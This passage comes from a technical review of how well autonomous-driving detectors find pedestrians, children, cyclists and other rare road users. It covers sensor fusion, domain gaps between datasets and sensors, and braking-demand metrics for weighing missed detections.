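| CenterPoint with camera filter (2022) | 86.6 | 5.3 | 31.6 | 35.8 |
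| Late fusion, earlier version | 87.7 | 8.8 | 37.7 | 55.9 |
| FOMO-3D | 90.7 | 29.8 | 40.1 | 60.2 |
| Late fusion, 2026 revision | 89.2 | 32.1 | 45.4 | 63.9 |

Ma and colleagues use late fusion to combine CenterPoint, a lidar detector, with Co-DINO, a camera detector. Each detector runs separately, and the software projects the lidar boxes onto the camera image to find which ones overlap a camera detection. If the two detections have different classes, the software keeps the lidar box but uses the camera's label and confidence score. If the classes match, it combines the scores. It multiplies the confidence score of lidar detections with no camera match by 0.4 and discards camera detections with no lidar match.

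Late fusion therefore never finds anyone the lidar detector missed, and its recall over all classes is slightly lower than CenterPoint's. The large gains for children and strollers come entirely from more accurate class labels and fewer false alarms. When Ma and colleagues replaced Co-DINO's camera detections with the human-made labels, the average AP for rare classes rose from 29.2% to 73.6%. So CenterPoint had already put boxes around most of these objects, and the main difficulty was classifying them.

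Matching boxes in the image also requires the camera and lidar to stay aligned. When Ma and colleagues added random errors of about 1° to the angle between them, mAP over the 18 classes fell from 57.0% to 54.3%, and with errors of 4° it fell to 51.3%. At 40 metres, an error of 1° shifts a box sideways by 0.7 metres, more than the width of a person.

*FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses large image models trained on internet data. One, OWLv2, learned from more than 10 billion image-text pairs and can search for a "stroller" without having seen the nuScenes labels. Another estimates the distance at every pixel. FOMO-3D uses these distances and the lidar data to turn OWLv2's 2D boxes into 3D ones, so unlike late fusion, it can add a person whom the lidar detector missed.

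The internet training seems to matter more than the network design. When Yang and colleagues replaced OWLv2 with a detector trained on nuImages, which has similarly few examples of rare classes, average AP for the rare group fell from 27.6% to 12.2%. They also tested FOMO-3D on their company's recordings of US highways, where people on foot are rare. At distances of up to 230 metres, its AP was 68.7% for people and 79.3% for cyclists, compared with 58.4% and 74.8% for a lidar-only version. FOMO-3D is too slow to run in a moving car, so Yang and colleagues suggest using it to label recordings.

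Detectors that use only cameras do less well. *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) trains a camera detector to link image content to the meaning of class names, using a model trained on captioned images. Average AP for the rare group rose from 3.2% to 6.0%, and a version with a much larger image network reached 20.8%. This average includes emergency vehicles and debris, so it doesn't show how much the method improved detection of children.

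Methods that improve results on rare classes can also worsen results on common ones. With the smaller network, SemLT3D lowered average AP for the common classes, which include adults, from 53.3% to 50.9%. Peri and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they added extra copies of rare objects for most of CenterPoint's training. AP rose from 4.3% to 7.4% for the rare group and fell from 77.1% to 73.8% for the common one. nuScenes has about a hundred adults for every child, so a small drop in AP for adults could mean more missed people overall.

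In *Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Road Users by Addressing Class Imbalance* (2025), Katare, Noguero and colleagues also tried resampling, along with altered copies of images and heavier penalties for mistakes on rare classes. They focused on pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists in nuScenes, and reported that the nuScenes detection score (NDS) rose from 80.6% to 83.7% for one network and from 83.8% to 87.1% for another. These scores are far above the 74.6% that Ma and colleagues report for late fusion on the standard ten classes, so they probably come from a different or easier test. An overall score also doesn't show whether detection improved more for cyclists than for pedestrians.

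All the rare-class figures on nuScenes are based on very few people. The validation set has 6,019 of the 34,149 frames with public labels. If rare road users are spread evenly across those frames, it contains about 360 boxes for children, 190 for strollers and 70 for personal mobility devices. One person can account for up to 40 boxes, so those 70 could come from only two riders. The difference between 29.8% and 32.1% for children is therefore too small to show which method is better.

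The late-fusion scores may also be somewhat too high. Ma and colleagues chose several settings, including two for each class, to maximize AP on "a validation set", and they report results on the official validation set. If both sets contain the same scenes, the settings may partly fit the particular children and strollers in them. The steps that use the per-class settings raised average AP for the rare group from 23.5% to 29.2%.

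### Mistaking a child for an adult

The AP of 32.1% for children reflects labelling errors as well as undetected children, so it doesn't mean that the detector missed two thirds of them. A child whom the detector finds but labels as an adult counts as a miss in the child score, and an adult whom it labels as a child counts as a false alarm.

Ma and colleagues suggest that perspective makes children hard to tell from adults. A child 1.1 metres tall and 13 metres from the camera appears about the same height in the image as a 1.7-metre adult 20 metres away. On flat ground, the child's feet appear lower in the image, which helps distinguish the two, but a parked car or a slope can remove that clue.

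Lidar measures distance directly, so it should be able to tell a child from an adult by height. At 13 metres, the beams of the nuScenes lidar are about 30 centimetres apart vertically, which is fine enough to distinguish a 1.1-metre child from a 1.7-metre adult. At 30 metres, the beams are 68 centimetres apart, more than the difference in height. When the camera and lidar detectors disagree, late fusion uses the camera's label, even if the lidar box is clearly too tall for a child.

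Whether this confusion matters for safety depends on what the car does with the label. If someone is already in the car's path, it has to brake whether that person is an adult or a child. Peri and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both argue that mislabelling a child is much better than missing one, which seems right. The label matters more when a child is standing at the kerb, because children are more likely to run out and a careful driver would slow down earlier. But a correct "child" label makes no difference if the car's planner treats all pedestrians alike.

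Other confusions have more direct consequences. Some datasets label a stroller as part of the adult pushing it, and the labelled box can still cover both. But a detector that reports only the adult misses the stroller, which enters the road first. If the stroller is a metre in front of the adult and they are moving at 1.3 metres per second, the predicted time of their arrival in the car's lane would be 0.8 seconds too late.

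Both papers include a version of AP that gives partial credit for confusing similar classes. With this credit, child AP for late fusion rises from 32.1% to 44.7%. When the evaluator scores the child class, a "child" report that lands on an adult no longer counts as a false alarm. A child whom the detector reports only as an adult still counts as missed, although credit would be more useful there. The higher score therefore shows that many false "child" reports were on other pedestrians, not how many children the detector found under any label.

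Recall is a better measure of this when any pedestrian label is accepted. CenterPoint's recall was then 95.5% and CMT's was 91.2%, partly because CMT can report at most 300 objects per frame. These figures include detections at any confidence, so recall at the threshold a car would use must be lower. They also combine all pedestrians, so they barely reflect how many children a detector finds.

### Age, sex and skin tone

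Comparing detection rates by age, sex or skin tone usually requires extra labels, such as those Fernández Llorca and colleagues added. Even then, differences in size, light and visibility can be mistaken for differences between groups of people.

Size is the main problem in comparing detection rates between age groups. At 40 metres, a child 1.1 metres tall and 35 centimetres wide returns about two points to the nuScenes lidar, half as many as an adult. If a detector misses more children than adults at that distance, this may be only because children are smaller. To find out whether it also has trouble recognising children for other reasons, a researcher would have to compare them with adults who return equally few points. The difference before correcting for size matters more for safety, because a missed child is at the same risk whatever the cause.

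Light complicates comparisons by skin tone. Annotators often can't judge skin tone at night, so a test on the people they did classify would contain too few night scenes. A difference might be largest in those scenes. If one group appeared more often after dark, a detector that performed badly at night would seem to perform badly on that group. Comparing people photographed in similar light and at similar sizes would avoid this but leave even fewer people to compare.

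Small samples limit these tests too. Annotators classified 1.9% of the people in EuroCity Persons as dark-skinned, so a sample of 10,000 people would include about 190 of them. With a miss rate of about 10%, the 95% margin of error for 190 people is more than 4 percentage points. A test of that size could reveal a large difference in miss rates, but finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists.

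### Distance and visibility

Ma and colleagues also split the late-fusion results by distance, and by whether an object had more or fewer lidar points than the typical object of its class. The table shows AP in per cent:

| Road user | Within 30 m | Beyond 30 m | Many lidar points | Few lidar points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 90.2 | 63.9 | 93.3 | 80.1 |
| Child | 37.0 | 1.5 | 43.9 | 14.0 |
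| Construction worker | 65.6 | 15.8 | 69.5 | 40.9 |
| Stroller | 42.0 | 40.5 | 53.4 | 32.7 |
| Personal mobility device | 48.9 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 41.3 |
| Bicycle | 81.3 | 26.5 | 88.4 | 58.2 |
| Motorcycle | 85.3 | 49.2 | 95.1 | 60.3 |
| Car | 93.5 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 73.7 |

The test scores pedestrians only up to 40 metres away, so for them "beyond 30 metres" means 30 to 40 metres. AP for adults falls by 26 points in that range. Lidar-only CenterPoint scores 57.8% on the same distant adults, so the cameras add much less there than one might expect from the overall bicycle and stroller results.

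At normal city speeds, these distances affect how much time a car has before it must brake. In the earlier example of a woman 40 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, the car has 1.9 seconds before it must brake firmly. If the detector doesn't find her until she is 30 metres away, the car has 1.2 seconds. At 65 km/h, detection at 30 metres leaves only 0.4 seconds.

The result for bicycles falls with distance from 81.3% to 26.5%, a much larger fall than for adults. Parked bicycles may account for part of it, since the results by distance don't separate them from ridden ones, and a bicycle without a rider should return fewer lidar points. A result for ridden bicycles alone would be more useful and could be calculated from the nuScenes labels.

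The score of zero for distant personal mobility devices is probably weak evidence about the detector. The whole validation set has only about 70 boxes for these devices, and likely only a handful are more than 30 metres away. The similar results for near and distant strollers may also be due to chance because of the small sample.

People who are partly hidden are also harder to detect. nuScenes annotators recorded how much of each object was visible in the camera images. CenterPoint detected 96.2% of objects that were at least 80% visible, but 84.1% of those less than 40% visible, so it missed the mostly hidden objects about four times as often. Late fusion had almost the same recall, at 95.9% and 83.2%.

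These figures cover all classes, so they mostly reflect results for cars and other common objects. A car that is 60% hidden can still show a metre or more of bodywork, while an equally hidden pedestrian may show only a head and shoulders. Recall for mostly hidden pedestrians could therefore be lower.

Ma and colleagues show examples in which the camera detector Co-DINO recognised a largely hidden car that the lidar detector missed. Late fusion then discarded the camera detection because it had no 3D position. The same rule would discard the detection of a child whose head was visible to a camera above the bonnet of a parked car but who returned too few lidar points to be detected. Removing unmatched detections may well improve AP by reducing false alarms, but in this situation a rough warning that someone is there would be more useful than no warning.

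### Night and rain

In tests by the nuScenes team in 2019, three detectors had a mean average precision (mAP) 36% to 58% lower on night scenes than on the whole validation set. These are relative losses, so a 36% loss would reduce an mAP of 30% to about 19%.

PointPillars, the lidar detector, lost the least at night, but its score still fell by more than a third. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness alone can't easily explain that drop. Night scenes also contain a different mix of objects, and annotators find it harder to label objects they can barely see in the images. The camera detectors lost about 20 percentage points more than PointPillars, which is probably a better, though still rough, estimate of how much darkness itself affected them. These losses are averages over ten classes and don't show how many more pedestrians each detector missed.

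Rain lowered the 2019 scores much less, but it can still cause problems, particularly for radar. Fong and colleagues explain that radar signals can bounce off wet roads and create returns where there is no object, which often confused inexperienced annotators. Vo and colleagues tested SemLT3D, a camera-based detector, on images with simulated snow and other kinds of degradation. It scored higher than the detector it was based on in every condition, but simulated snow doesn't reproduce everything about real snowfall, such as hoods and umbrellas hiding pedestrians' faces.

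The newer lidar-camera detectors have much higher average scores than those of 2019, but this doesn't show that they have closed the gap at night. Ma and colleagues split their results by distance, number of lidar points and visibility, but not by light or weather. Late fusion could make some night detections worse. If the lidar detector detects a pedestrian in dark clothes with a confidence of 0.9 and the camera detector misses her, the software reduces the score to 0.36, and a car with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would discard the detection.

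The average score would barely reflect such a problem, because nuScenes contains so few night scenes. Suppose that a detector finds 95% of pedestrians by day and 65% at night, and that 11.6% of the pedestrians appear at night, the same as the share of night frames. Its overall recall would be 91.5%, only 3.5 percentage points below its daytime recall.

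## Detectors tested on cities and sensors they were not trained on

Most benchmark scores come from detectors trained and tested on recordings made by the same team with the same sensors, often in the same streets. In a cross-dataset test, researchers train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. The domain gap is the performance it loses because the new data differ from its training data.

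Datasets differ in difficulty, so a detector tested on a new dataset should be compared with one trained on that dataset. In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) trained the image detector Cascade R-CNN on CityPersons and tested it on the Caltech benchmark from Los Angeles. Its log-average miss rate on Caltech was 8.8%, which was 2.6 percentage points higher than when the same detector was trained on Caltech (6.2%), although lower than its 11.2% on CityPersons.

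A detector may perform worse on a new dataset because the places, people, sensors or labelling rules differ, or because its design was tuned to a familiar test set. Most cross-dataset tests change several of these factors at once.

### San Francisco and the suburbs

In 2019 Waymo ran a test in which the sensors and labelling rules stayed the same. Sun and colleagues trained a lidar detector on scenes from San Francisco, on suburban scenes from Phoenix and Mountain View, or on both. The table shows APH in per cent on the wider LEVEL_2 set:

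| Trained on | Pedestrians in San Francisco | Pedestrians in the suburbs | Vehicles in San Francisco | Vehicles in the suburbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 47.6 | 19.9 | 49.2 | 36.7 |
| Suburbs | 29.7 | 20.6 | 42.5 | 44.0 |
| Both | 46.0 | 25.7 | 50.3 | 45.3 |

Training a detector in the suburbs instead of in San Francisco lowered its score on San Francisco pedestrians by 17.9 points, or 38%. (The paper's text gives a loss of 19.8 points, which doesn't match its table.) But the suburbs supplied only 210,000 pedestrian labels, while San Francisco supplied 2 million. In the test described earlier, training on a random tenth of all the scenes, with about 220,000 pedestrian labels, lowered pedestrian APH by 36%. A shortage of labels could therefore explain nearly all of the loss. The suburban labels were probably more varied than those in the random tenth, because they came from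 389 scenes rather than about 80, so location may also have had some effect.

The results in the suburbs are better evidence that place matters. The San Francisco detector was trained on ten times as many pedestrian labels as the local one, yet it did no better at detecting pedestrians there. If place made no difference, that much extra data should have helped considerably. San Francisco also supplied more vehicle labels (2.9 million against 1.9 million), but its detector scored 7.3 points lower on vehicles in the suburbs than the local one, so a lack of data can't explain the gap.

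So the test is evidence that location affects detection, but the 17.9-point loss doesn't measure how much it affects pedestrian detection. To measure that, Waymo would have to train a detector on San Francisco scenes with only about 210,000 pedestrian labels and compare it with the suburban detector.

Regional differences affect the detection of cars and people differently. *MDT3D* (2023) cites earlier work that found regional differences in object size to be a main reason lidar detectors lose accuracy abroad. In *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained the detector SECOND on American cars from the Waymo data and tested it on KITTI, which was recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany. Car AP was 16.4%. It rose to 66.8% without retraining when they resized the template box from which the detector starts its estimates,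 but they needed German labels to choose the size.

People probably vary less in size between countries than cars do. When Eskandar and colleagues trained nine detectors on Waymo's cars, pedestrians and cyclists together, all nine scored higher on KITTI's pedestrians than on its cars. CenterPoint, for example, had an AP of 53.4% for pedestrians and 13.8% for cars. KITTI's stricter overlap rule for cars explains part of the difference, but a large domain gap for cars doesn't imply an equally large one for pedestrians.

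### Tuning to a familiar test set

Hasan and colleagues suspected that researchers had fitted their pedestrian detectors too closely to the popular benchmarks, for instance through preset box shapes. They compared specialised detectors with general-purpose ones. The table gives log-average miss rates in per cent on the reasonable subset, where lower is better:

| Detector | Caltech, trained there | Caltech, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons, trained there | CityPersons, trained on Caltech |
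|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet (specialised) | 4.1 | 10.2 | 8.8 | 41.4 |
| Cascade R-CNN (general) | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11.2 | 36.5 |
| FRCNN, adapted to pedestrians | 8.7 | 21.1 | 15.4 | 46.9 |
| FRCNN, plain | 12.2 | 17.6 | 24.1 | 52.4 |

BGCNet and Cascade R-CNN use the same underlying image network. BGCNet outperforms Cascade R-CNN in both tests on the dataset they were trained on but does worse in both tests on other datasets, so someone choosing between them for a new city by benchmark rank would have picked the worse one.

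The two versions of FRCNN are a closer comparison because they differ only in the adaptations, and their results are mixed. The plain version did better than the adapted one when tested on Caltech but worse when tested on CityPersons.

Tuning also can't explain why every detector trained on Caltech did so badly on CityPersons. The larger cause there is probably a lack of variety in the training data. Caltech's 42,782 images contain only 1,273 different people, whereas CityPersons' 2,975 training images contain 19,238.

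### Different labelling rules

A detector can score lower on a new dataset even when its detections are correct, because datasets define their classes differently. For example, a detector trained on nuScenes will report parked bicycles, and each one would count as a false alarm in Waymo's cyclist score.

*UniFlow* (2025) suggests that such labelling conflicts may explain why merging lidar datasets has produced worse detectors than training on one. Its example is that nuScenes boxes leave out the rider while Waymo's include them, which seems inconsistent with nuScenes counting a bicycle and its rider as one vehicle. The paper's experimental results are more persuasive. Merging Waymo, nuScenes and Argoverse 2 improved networks that estimate how each lidar point moves, a task that doesn't depend on class names. The sensors also differed between those datasets, so sensor differences alone don't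 make merging harmful.

In tests by Eskandar and colleagues, CenterPoint trained on Waymo had a cyclist AP of 42.4% on KITTI, which defines cyclists similarly to Waymo, and 0.5% on nuScenes. The sparser nuScenes lidar is a likelier main cause than differences in labelling rules, because pedestrian AP fell almost as far, from 53.4% to 5.6%. Nobody seems to have measured how much labelling rules alone lower cyclist scores.

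### Different sensors and missing lidar beams

Isolating the sensor requires recording the same scene with several. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR-CS Dataset*, did this in simulation, placing computer models of people and vehicles in real scanned streets and calculating what each type of lidar would return. These are their pedestrian AP results for CenterPoint, in per cent:

| Trained on | Tested with 64 beams | Tested with 32 beams | Tested with 16 beams |
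|---|---|---|---|
| 64 beams | 59.2 | 32.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 beams | 34.5 | 41.5 | 34.3 |
| 16 beams | 5.4 | 34.9 | 34.4 |

Moving the 64-beam detector to a 16-beam lidar lowers pedestrian AP by about 39 points. Retraining it for the new sensor recovers about 14 of them. The other 25 or so are lost because 16 beams return less information.

A detector can also perform worse on a lidar with more beams. A detector trained on 16-beam data finds almost no pedestrians in 64-beam data, although it receives far more points from each person. Some other sensor changes have little effect. The detector trained on 64 beams scored 57.1% on a 40-beam lidar with a different layout, close to the 58.2% of a detector trained on that sensor.

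The effect was smaller with real sensors. In *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks*, Richter, Faion and colleagues (2022) drove 7,800 km through 33 European cities with 64-beam and 32-beam lidars recording at the same time. Training on the same sensor used for testing raised AP by 6% to 7% in relative terms. A detector trained on the 32-beam lidar also gained 11% when given 64-beam data, instead of performing much worse. The two sensors were closer in resolution than the extremes in the simulation, and the figures combine all types of object, so the effect on pedestrians may have been larger.

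Losing lidar beams reduces detection of pedestrians and cyclists more than detection of cars. Eskandar and colleagues trained their nine detectors on KITTI's full 64-beam data, then deleted beams from the test recordings to imitate a coarser or partly failed sensor. Between 32 and 16 beams, the detectors kept 62% to 75% of their AP for cars, but only 34% to 57% for pedestrians and 32% to 52% for cyclists. This is consistent with the small number of points a person returns even with all the beams working. Robustness results for cars alone would therefore greatly understate the loss for pedestrians and cyclists.

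Detectors trained on Waymo's mostly dry scenes had pedestrian AP from 5.9% (PointRCNN) to 30.7% (CenterPoint) when tested in rainy Kirkland, Washington. Without a detector trained in Kirkland, or dry recordings from the same streets, it's impossible to tell how much of the difficulty came from the rain.

Changing a camera's lens can make a detector misjudge distance. The front camera in the Waymo data has a focal length of 2,059 pixels, and the one in nuScenes has a focal length of 1,266 (Kotb, Meier and colleagues, 2026, *MAGneT-3D*). A pedestrian 40 metres away in a Waymo image therefore appears about as tall as one 25 metres away in a nuScenes image. A network that learned from nuScenes to judge distance by apparent size will place the Waymo pedestrian about 15 metres too close.

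A detector can also miss objects when the new camera has a wider view than the one it was trained on. Kotb and colleagues trained StreamPETR, an established camera detector, on nuScenes, where the front camera covers 70°. On the Chinese dataset ONCE, the labelled objects were spread over 92°, but StreamPETR's detections covered only 73°. It had learned where objects usually appear in the picture and detected little near the edges, where a person about to cross may first appear.

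### Larger and more varied training data

By 2020, varied training data had closed much of the gap for detectors that draw two-dimensional boxes around clearly visible pedestrians. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN first on Wider Pedestrian, a collection of street and surveillance images, and then on EuroCity Persons. Without training on any images from CityPersons or Caltech, the detector had a miss rate of 9.7% on CityPersons and 2.5% on Caltech. When trained on each dataset's own images, the same detector had miss rates of 11.2% and 6.2%.

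However, both targets are small datasets. On the much larger EuroCity Persons, local training gave 6.9%, and the best result without it was 16.1%. *Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the study, also found that transformers, a newer type of network, handled large differences between datasets less well than older convolutional networks.

More recent tests still find large losses when training data are narrow. Bhowmick, Özeren and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception*, trained the image detector YOLOv7 on 6,000 images from either KITTI or the American BDD100K. On KITTI's pedestrians, the detector reached an AP of 88.0% when trained on KITTI and 64.1% when trained on BDD100K. On BDD100K's pedestrians, AP fell from 67.3% with BDD100K training to 11.1% with KITTI training.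 Training on KITTI is close to a worst case because it has only dry, daytime scenes from one city. They also started each network from random values, whereas developers normally start from one already trained on a large image collection.

Adding 6,000 synthetic images with computer-generated pedestrians raised AP by 3.7 points on KITTI and 2.7 on BDD100K. For lidar, adding synthetic point clouds lowered pedestrian AP from 48.0% to 45.2% on KITTI and from 34.4% to 27.5% on A2D2, a dataset from Audi. Some of these lidar figures are unreliable, because a second test in the same paper gives only 13.0% for a detector trained and tested on KITTI.

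Camera-based 3D detection has the widest remaining gap. Kotb and colleagues tested detectors that use video from a single camera, averaging AP over vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles. On Waymo, StreamPETR reached 4.8% when trained on nuScenes and 34.5% when trained on Waymo. Their own detector corrects for focal length and finds likely objects in each new image instead of relying on learned positions. Trained on nuScenes, it reached 10.1% on Waymo, about twice StreamPETR's score but less than a third of the 34.5% it reached when trained on Waymo.

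Models trained on broad collections of data do better on unfamiliar datasets. *WildDet3D* (2026), which finds objects that a user names in text or marks with a box, was trained on six datasets, including KITTI and nuScenes. On Argoverse 2, which was not among them, it scored an AP of 43.4%, compared with 14.8% for the previous best model of this kind. That is a large advance, but the comparison combines 26 classes and includes no detector trained on Argoverse 2, so it does not show how far the model still falls short of such a detector on pedestrians.

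Varied pre-training data also helped in a 2026 contest for fixed traffic cameras, where entrants could see neither the training images nor those from the new city. The winning entry, described in *Rethinking Pre-Training and Augmentation for Zero-Shot Cross-City Object Detection* (Pham, Ho and colleagues, 2026), reached an mAP of 47.5%, about twice its baseline. Accuracy rose steadily as the mixed pre-training set grew from 25,000 to 40,000 images, but higher image resolution and a larger model also contributed to the final score.

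### From cars to a bicycle

In *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection*, Finkbeiner and colleagues tested four detectors trained on nuScenes, which was recorded from cars, on data from a bicycle in Munich. The bicycle carried two 128-beam lidars, mounted lower than on a car. The test used 86 frames with human-checked labels and is one of the few 3D transfer tests with separate results for cyclists.

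They then adapted the detectors with 941 other frames that no human had labelled. A group of detectors trained on Waymo, nuScenes and Lyft, another driving dataset, searched these frames. Software merged their reports, linked them into tracks and saved the results as training labels, which included 4,311 pedestrian and 2,131 cyclist boxes. The table shows AP in per cent before and after this extra training:

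| Detector | Pedestrians before | Pedestrians after | Cyclists before | Cyclists after | Vehicles before | Vehicles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 27.9 | 59.7 | 48.9 | 74.4 | 68.5 | 81.3 |
| SECOND | 44.1 | 68.3 | 47.0 | 73.5 | 78.6 | 80.7 |
| TransFusion-L | 49.7 | 69.8 | 58.4 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 83.8 |
| VoxelNeXt | 51.8 | 70.5 | 59.5 | 77.7 | 79.3 | 83.5 |

Before adaptation, the detectors often mistook poles and plants for pedestrians, which the paper attributes to the lidar's low position. Some of the cyclist errors may instead come from different labelling rules for parked bicycles.

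All four adapted detectors did better than the automatic labels they had learned from. Those labels had an AP of 51.7% for pedestrians and 60.2% for cyclists when scored against the human-checked boxes. The detectors could do better because the labelling errors were partly random, and a network trained on thousands of examples learns what they have in common.

The paper concludes that adaptation recovered most of the domain gap. The gains are large, at 18 to 32 points for pedestrians and cyclists, but the share of the gap they closed is unknown because the researchers didn't train a detector on human-made labels from the bicycle. The test is also small, with 396 pedestrian and 365 cyclist boxes across three scenes, which could come from as few as 14 pedestrians and 13 cyclists. The human checkers started from the automatic labels, which may favour detectors trained to draw similar boxes.

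### Retraining on a fleet's own streets

A robotaxi company can reply that it trains its detectors on recordings from its own sensors, in the area where its cars drive, with one set of labelling rules. This is a good reply to the most dramatic results, because retraining removes the conflict between labelling rules and the mismatch between sensors. The bicycle study suggests that much of this can be done without manual labelling. A pedestrian AP of 5% or 10% on another organisation's dataset therefore doesn't predict how a robotaxi will perform in its home city.

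Retraining can't restore information that the sensor never recorded, so it can't recover the 25 points of pedestrian AP lost between 64 and 16 beams. It also has to be repeated when a company changes its lidar, which makes its old labels less useful, or enters a new city, where it has few recordings at first. Waymo's comparison suggests that data from elsewhere help but don't replace local data. Adding San Francisco scenes to the suburban training data raised pedestrian APH in the suburbs from 20.6% to 25.7%, while training on San Francisco scenes alone gave 19.9%.

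The reply is weaker for driver assistance in consumer cars. Owners can drive these cars on any road, so the maker can't limit them to streets where it has collected data.

Even a company that retrains its detector may gradually fit it to the people in a particular set of recordings if it checks every new version on them, as researchers did with the Caltech benchmark. It can avoid this by keeping some streets out of development altogether. Waymo took the scenes for its public test set from a separate geographical area for this reason, but outsiders can't see whether companies do the same with their private tests.

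## Metrics that weigh a missed person by danger

A detector loses as much average precision (AP) for missing a pedestrian behind a garden fence as for missing one in the car's path. Exclusion rules don't solve this, because they select people by visibility, lidar points or distance. Feifel and colleagues' foreground category comes closer, but it uses only a person's height in the image. Since about 2020, several groups have proposed metrics that weight each error by the harm it might cause. Most of these metrics base the weight on distances and speeds. Others measure how much the error changes a planner's route.

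### Time to collision and braking demand

The most common measure of urgency is time to collision (TTC), the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. TTC doesn't show how hard the car would have to brake. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate this braking demand as:

a = v² ÷ [2 × (R − v × t)]

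Here v is the closing speed, R is the distance to the object, and t is the delay between sensing the object and braking, set at 0.3 seconds. The result is the constant deceleration that would just prevent contact.

At 50 km/h, a car covers 4.2 metres in 0.3 seconds. If it first detects a standing pedestrian 30 metres ahead, it has 25.8 metres left and must brake at 3.7 metres per second squared (m/s²). If it first detects her at 15 metres, it has 10.8 metres left and must brake at 8.9 m/s², close to the 10 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues take as the limit for emergency braking. The table gives more cases:

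| Distance at first detection | TTC at 50 km/h | Braking demand at 50 km/h | TTC at 30 km/h | Braking demand at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 2.9 s | 2.7 m/s² | 4.8 s | 0.9 m/s² |
| 30 m | 2.2 s | 3.7 m/s² | 3.6 s | 1.3 m/s² |
| 20 m | 1.4 s | 6.1 m/s² | 2.4 s | 2.0 m/s² |
| 15 m | 1.1 s | 8.9 m/s² | 1.8 s | 2.8 m/s² |

Time to collision (TTC) is nearly the same for a car at 50 km/h that is 30 metres away (2.2 seconds) and one at 30 km/h that is 20 metres away (2.4 seconds), but the faster car has to brake almost twice as hard to stop in time.

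### How long a person goes undetected

A brief miss hardly changes how hard the car must brake. If a lidar turns 20 times a second and the detector misses a pedestrian 30 metres away for one turn, the car travels another 0.7 metres and the required deceleration rises from 3.7 to 3.8 m/s². If the detector misses her for 22 turns in a row, or 1.1 seconds, the car is then 15 metres away and needs an emergency stop.

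Recall per frame can't distinguish brief, independent misses spread over many people from one person whom the detector never finds, because both can produce a recall of 90%.

The nuScenes tracking benchmark includes two measures of duration. Track initialization duration is the time from an object's first appearance in the labels until the system first detects it. Longest gap duration is the longest continuous time the object goes undetected, whether before or after that first detection. For an object that the system never tracks, both equal the whole time it was in view. If a cyclist is in view for 10 seconds, and the system detects him after 1 second and later loses him for 2 seconds, the initialization duration is 1 second and the longest gap is 2 seconds.

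These measures can separate detectors with nearly the same mean average precision (mAP), such as PointPillars (lidar) and MonoDIS (camera) in 2019. With the same tracking software, PointPillars took an average of 4.6 seconds to first detect an object, and its longest gap in tracking an object averaged 5.9 seconds. MonoDIS averaged 1.4 and 3.4 seconds. For the best entry in that year's tracking contest, the longest gap averaged 1.4 seconds.

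These averages include vehicles and distant objects, so they don't show that a pedestrian in front of the car stayed undetected for six seconds. They also give a two-second gap in detecting a parked car the same weight as a two-second gap in detecting a child crossing the road. A danger-weighted metric has to combine the duration of a miss with the person's position and movement.

### Braking demand applied to detection errors

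Kaul and colleagues calculate the braking demand in every frame in which the detector misses an object, and take the highest value as the object's maximum deceleration rate. In the 50 km/h example, a pedestrian whom the detector misses until she is 15 metres away would score about 8.9 m/s². The full calculation also allows for the missed object's acceleration.

False alarms have a different measure, false speed reduction, which is the average braking demand multiplied by the time the false object persists. A false object that would require gentle braking at 1 m/s² for 5 seconds scores 5 m/s, while one that would require 6 m/s² for half a second scores 3 m/s. A third measure, lateral evasion acceleration, estimates how sharply the car would have to steer to avoid the object.

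The paper treats a miss as critical from 4 m/s² and a false alarm as critical from a speed loss of 2.5 metres per second. It applied the measures to three combinations of detector and tracker on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the criticality thresholds. These are the results for cars on nuScenes, where each count is one object followed over time:

| System | Missed cars | Critical misses | False cars | Critical false alarms |
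|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii with AB3DMOT (lidar) | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 |
| BEVFusion (lidar and cameras) | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 |

BEVFusion had more critical misses than either of the other two detectors but raised only about a tenth as many false alarms. All three ran at a confidence threshold of 0.1, which can be strict for one detector and lenient for another. A lower threshold might have given BEVFusion fewer misses and more false alarms, so these results don't show that it is the most dangerous of the three.

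Many of the "critical" misses probably weren't dangerous. About 90% of the critical missed cars on nuScenes were outside the recording car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. They still counted because the collision check that selects which errors to score ignores lanes and kerbs. It includes any error where the two vehicles could meet within 5 seconds if each moved within set limits. One limit allows a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², enough to move each vehicle 25 metres sideways in that time.

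This check kept 98% of the missed objects as potentially dangerous, while a stricter one, which assumes that both vehicles keep to one predicted path, kept 2%. The number of dangerous errors therefore depends far more on the collision check than on the choice among the three detectors. However, the stricter check can leave out a collision that would happen only if somebody turned.

The rule for matching detections adds another uncertainty. If a detector reports a car 2.1 metres from its true position, just beyond the 2-metre limit, the car counts as missed and may receive a high braking demand, although a planner could probably have handled the error. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the measures to find failures worth reviewing, but write that the measures can't certify a system as safe or replace closed-loop tests, in which the car's reactions change what happens next.

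The published results cover only cars and trucks, and the braking formula suits a car ahead in the same lane better than a pedestrian crossing the road. The formula uses only speed along the car's direction of travel, so a person crossing at right angles counts as standing still. If a woman 30 metres ahead will leave the car's path in 0.7 seconds and the car needs 2.2 seconds to reach her, she will be clear well before it arrives, but the formula still gives a required deceleration of 3.7 m/s².

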